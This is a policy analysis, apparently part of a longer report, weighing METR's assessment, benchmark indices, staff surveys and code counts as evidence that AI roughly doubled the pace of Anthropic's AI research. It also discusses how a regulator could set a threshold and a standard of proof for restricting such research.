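No AI company has published a trial that a regulator could apply this rule to. The most detailed outside evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The investigation ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

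thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

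METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project team supported the estimate of twice as fast, but some disagreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent gain at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

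The Indian Express reported that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An outsider with only the public models would have had much less evidence of the change in slope, because the change is recent and clearest in the newest models.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

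Benchmarks also tend to test work that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, since the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world impact.

### How METR estimated AI's share

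METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no comparison arm, because there is only one Anthropic and it uses AI throughout. Instead, METR looked for other possible causes of the acceleration, then checked whether the remaining evidence was consistent with AI being the cause.

It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing fitted AI as the cause, because the scores began to rise faster in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work, mainly by assisting them and less by doing research autonomously. METR considered their accounts consistent with a doubling,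 but hard to interpret.

This reasoning depends on having a good list of other causes. The argument from timing is also weaker than it looks. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and if those causes started the acceleration, its coincidence with a better Claude is little evidence of AI's effect.

The size of AI's effect also depends on what the 80% is a share of. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic could still have crossed its own threshold, because its policy requires only that a doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. A legal threshold should specify whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or just most of it.

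A randomized trial could not have measured the 80% directly. It would have compared tasks done with and without AI in autumn 2026, whereas METR needed to know how the whole company would have progressed over a year without AI. But a trial could have tested whether the 80% was believable. In Cotra's simple model, AI can raise the overall pace to 1.8 times the old one only if it makes researchers about 5 to 7 times as fast, or slightly faster than that if the easy improvements are running out. If the trial had found that AI made researchers only twice as fast, the model would have implied an overall pace of just 1.2 to 1.3 times the old one, which would have cast serious doubt on METR's estimate. Finding that AI made them 7 times as fast would have removed that doubt, but it would not have proved the estimate right.

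A trial's main result would also have been easier to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Competitors would learn from a single speedup factor that AI helps, which they already know, but not how Anthropic uses it.

### How critics and Anthropic responded

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. 80,000 Hours reports that, after allowing for the jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and this also matched the scores well. There have been too few models since October 2025 to tell how much of the rise is a jump and how much is a lasting change in pace.

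The difference matters for policy because a company can't repeat a one-off jump without another large increase in training compute, whereas AI that speeds up research may keep speeding it up.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence strengthened its view. That makes Ord's objection less damaging to METR, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

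Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator in confidence. thezvi endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic.

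METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (KSL) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

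The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but no evidence of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that has to report only whether it is above a threshold can describe a near tie in its own favour. Requiring the estimate and its interval would have prevented this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

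The decision rule gives a similar answer for METR's later figures. Based on the estimate of 1.9 and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a rough calculation puts the probability that the true figure is above 2 at about 40%. That is enough for action if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but far from enough if the whole interval must be above 2. Anthropic first told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said in its latest filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

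### What staff surveys can show

In its May 2026 survey, METR asked people how AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question, and 3 times the speed. METR expects speed to rise more than value. Answers to related questions agreed moderately well, and only 3% of respondents gave answers odd enough to remove.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, as METR's 2025 trial showed. METR also noted that its own staff, who know this research well, gave lower estimates than other respondents.

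Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026, 130 of them gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, which Anthropic considered somewhat too high, according to The Decoder. The later figure of about 12 came from informal Slack polls and was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. People who like the newest model are probably more likely to answer such a poll, so the rise between polls may partly reflect who replied.

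Cotra finds it striking that the polls' figure of 12 is close to her estimate of ten. But because of the square root in her model, very different speedups imply fairly similar rates of progress. A true speedup of 12 would imply an overall pace of 2.2 to 2.6, and a true speedup of 3 would still imply 1.4 to 1.5. The polls' figure could therefore be four times too high and still be compatible with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the polls do little to narrow that range.

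Better surveys are possible. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to define precisely what it means by acceleration and suggests that a third party question the staff. A regulator could require both. It could also attach a short survey to each trial and compare what people in the AI arm believed with what the trial measured. If the gap stayed about the same from year to year, the surveys would be a cheap way to track changes between trials.

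### What code counts and company indices can show

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the increase implies for research output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and if code and other work can partly replace each other in the standard Cobb-Douglas way, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. All the models he tried gave a factor above 2. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

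The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. According to a comment on Kwa's note, if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of both. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that researchers can usefully replace other work with code or that they don't need much of the code, and counting lines can't distinguish between the two.

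Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company reported in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index can show where autonomy is growing, which a trial of AI assistance could miss. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure speed. If Claude's 26% took no human time and people did the rest as before, the speedup factor would be 1/0.74 = 1.35. The true factor could be lower, because supervision takes time, or much higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%.

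Benchmark indices come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, because they track how fast models improve, but they can't identify the cause. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures had sped up since 2023, and that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. This change in how companies train models can be explained without AI doing the research. It can't account for all of METR's result, because reasoning models were already part of the period before October 2025, but a new training method can look like AI-driven acceleration on a chart.

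### What observational studies of output can show

Observational studies compare people or firms that adopted AI with others that did not, without assigning AI use at random. A 2025 study by He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first. That gain faded, but their code stayed more complex and drew more warnings from automated checks. Chen and Stratton found that AI agents increased the volume of code but not the number of software releases.

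Both studies followed whole projects or firms over months, so they could detect problems that a trial of day-long tasks would miss, such as code that is harder to maintain or work waiting for review. These results are a good reason not to assume that completing tasks faster means finishing products faster.

The comparisons are valid only if adopters' and non-adopters' output would have followed the same trend without AI. A project might adopt a tool just as it starts a burst of work, and its output would then rise and fall even if the tool did nothing. In the Copilot experiments, some estimates based on who adopted the tool were far above the randomized estimates, and others were far below.

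The larger problem for a frontier developer is that it has no comparison group, because all its research teams use AI and so do its competitors. A regulator could compare teams that use more AI with teams that use less, but how much a team uses depends on its work, which also affects its output. The best opportunity for a comparison is when a tool fails for reasons unrelated to the research. If an outage cut half the teams off from the company's models for two days, a regulator could compare their output with the other half's. Two days would show little about long projects, though, because researchers would put off whatever needed AI.

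### Whether to wait for trial evidence

People who want trial evidence before the government restricts anything have a serious case, because every other measure rests on staff opinions, non-randomized comparisons, or records that outsiders can't see. Restrictions also need to target whatever is speeding up progress. If a new training method had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, limiting its researchers' use of AI would burden the company heavily without much slowing the development of its models. A court would want to know why the regulator thought AI use was the cause.

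One argument against waiting is that the situation may change quickly. Cotra argues that faster AI progress produces better AI researchers, which make progress faster still, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times and it is not confident. A first trial could take longer than METR's eleven weeks, since the biology trial needed a year or more. If progress kept accelerating, a regulator that had promised to wait would be acting on old evidence.

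Forecasters' recent record supports this side. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and told others after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. The evidence that changed his mind was not randomized, and most of it was not public. Davidson also now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but he thinks the report is only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after that. If he is right, there may be more time to collect evidence than the extrapolation suggests.

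A trial wouldn't end the argument either, because two people who agreed that researchers were four times as fast could still disagree about whether progress was 1.2 or 1.7 times as fast if they differed on how much progress depends on compute. If regulators had to wait for a trial before acting, a company that opposed restrictions would have two chances to delay them, first by postponing the trial and then by disputing how to convert researchers' speed into overall progress.

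The standard of proof should therefore depend on the action. METR's findings are already strong enough to justify measures that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as tighter security, confidential access to the redacted evidence and an early trial. For restrictions on research itself, a law could presume that AI caused any measured acceleration unless the company produced good evidence that it had not. That presumption would give the company a reason to finish the trial quickly. A registered trial under outside control, with a factor of 2 or less and little leakage, would be strong evidence against a claim that AI had doubled the pace.
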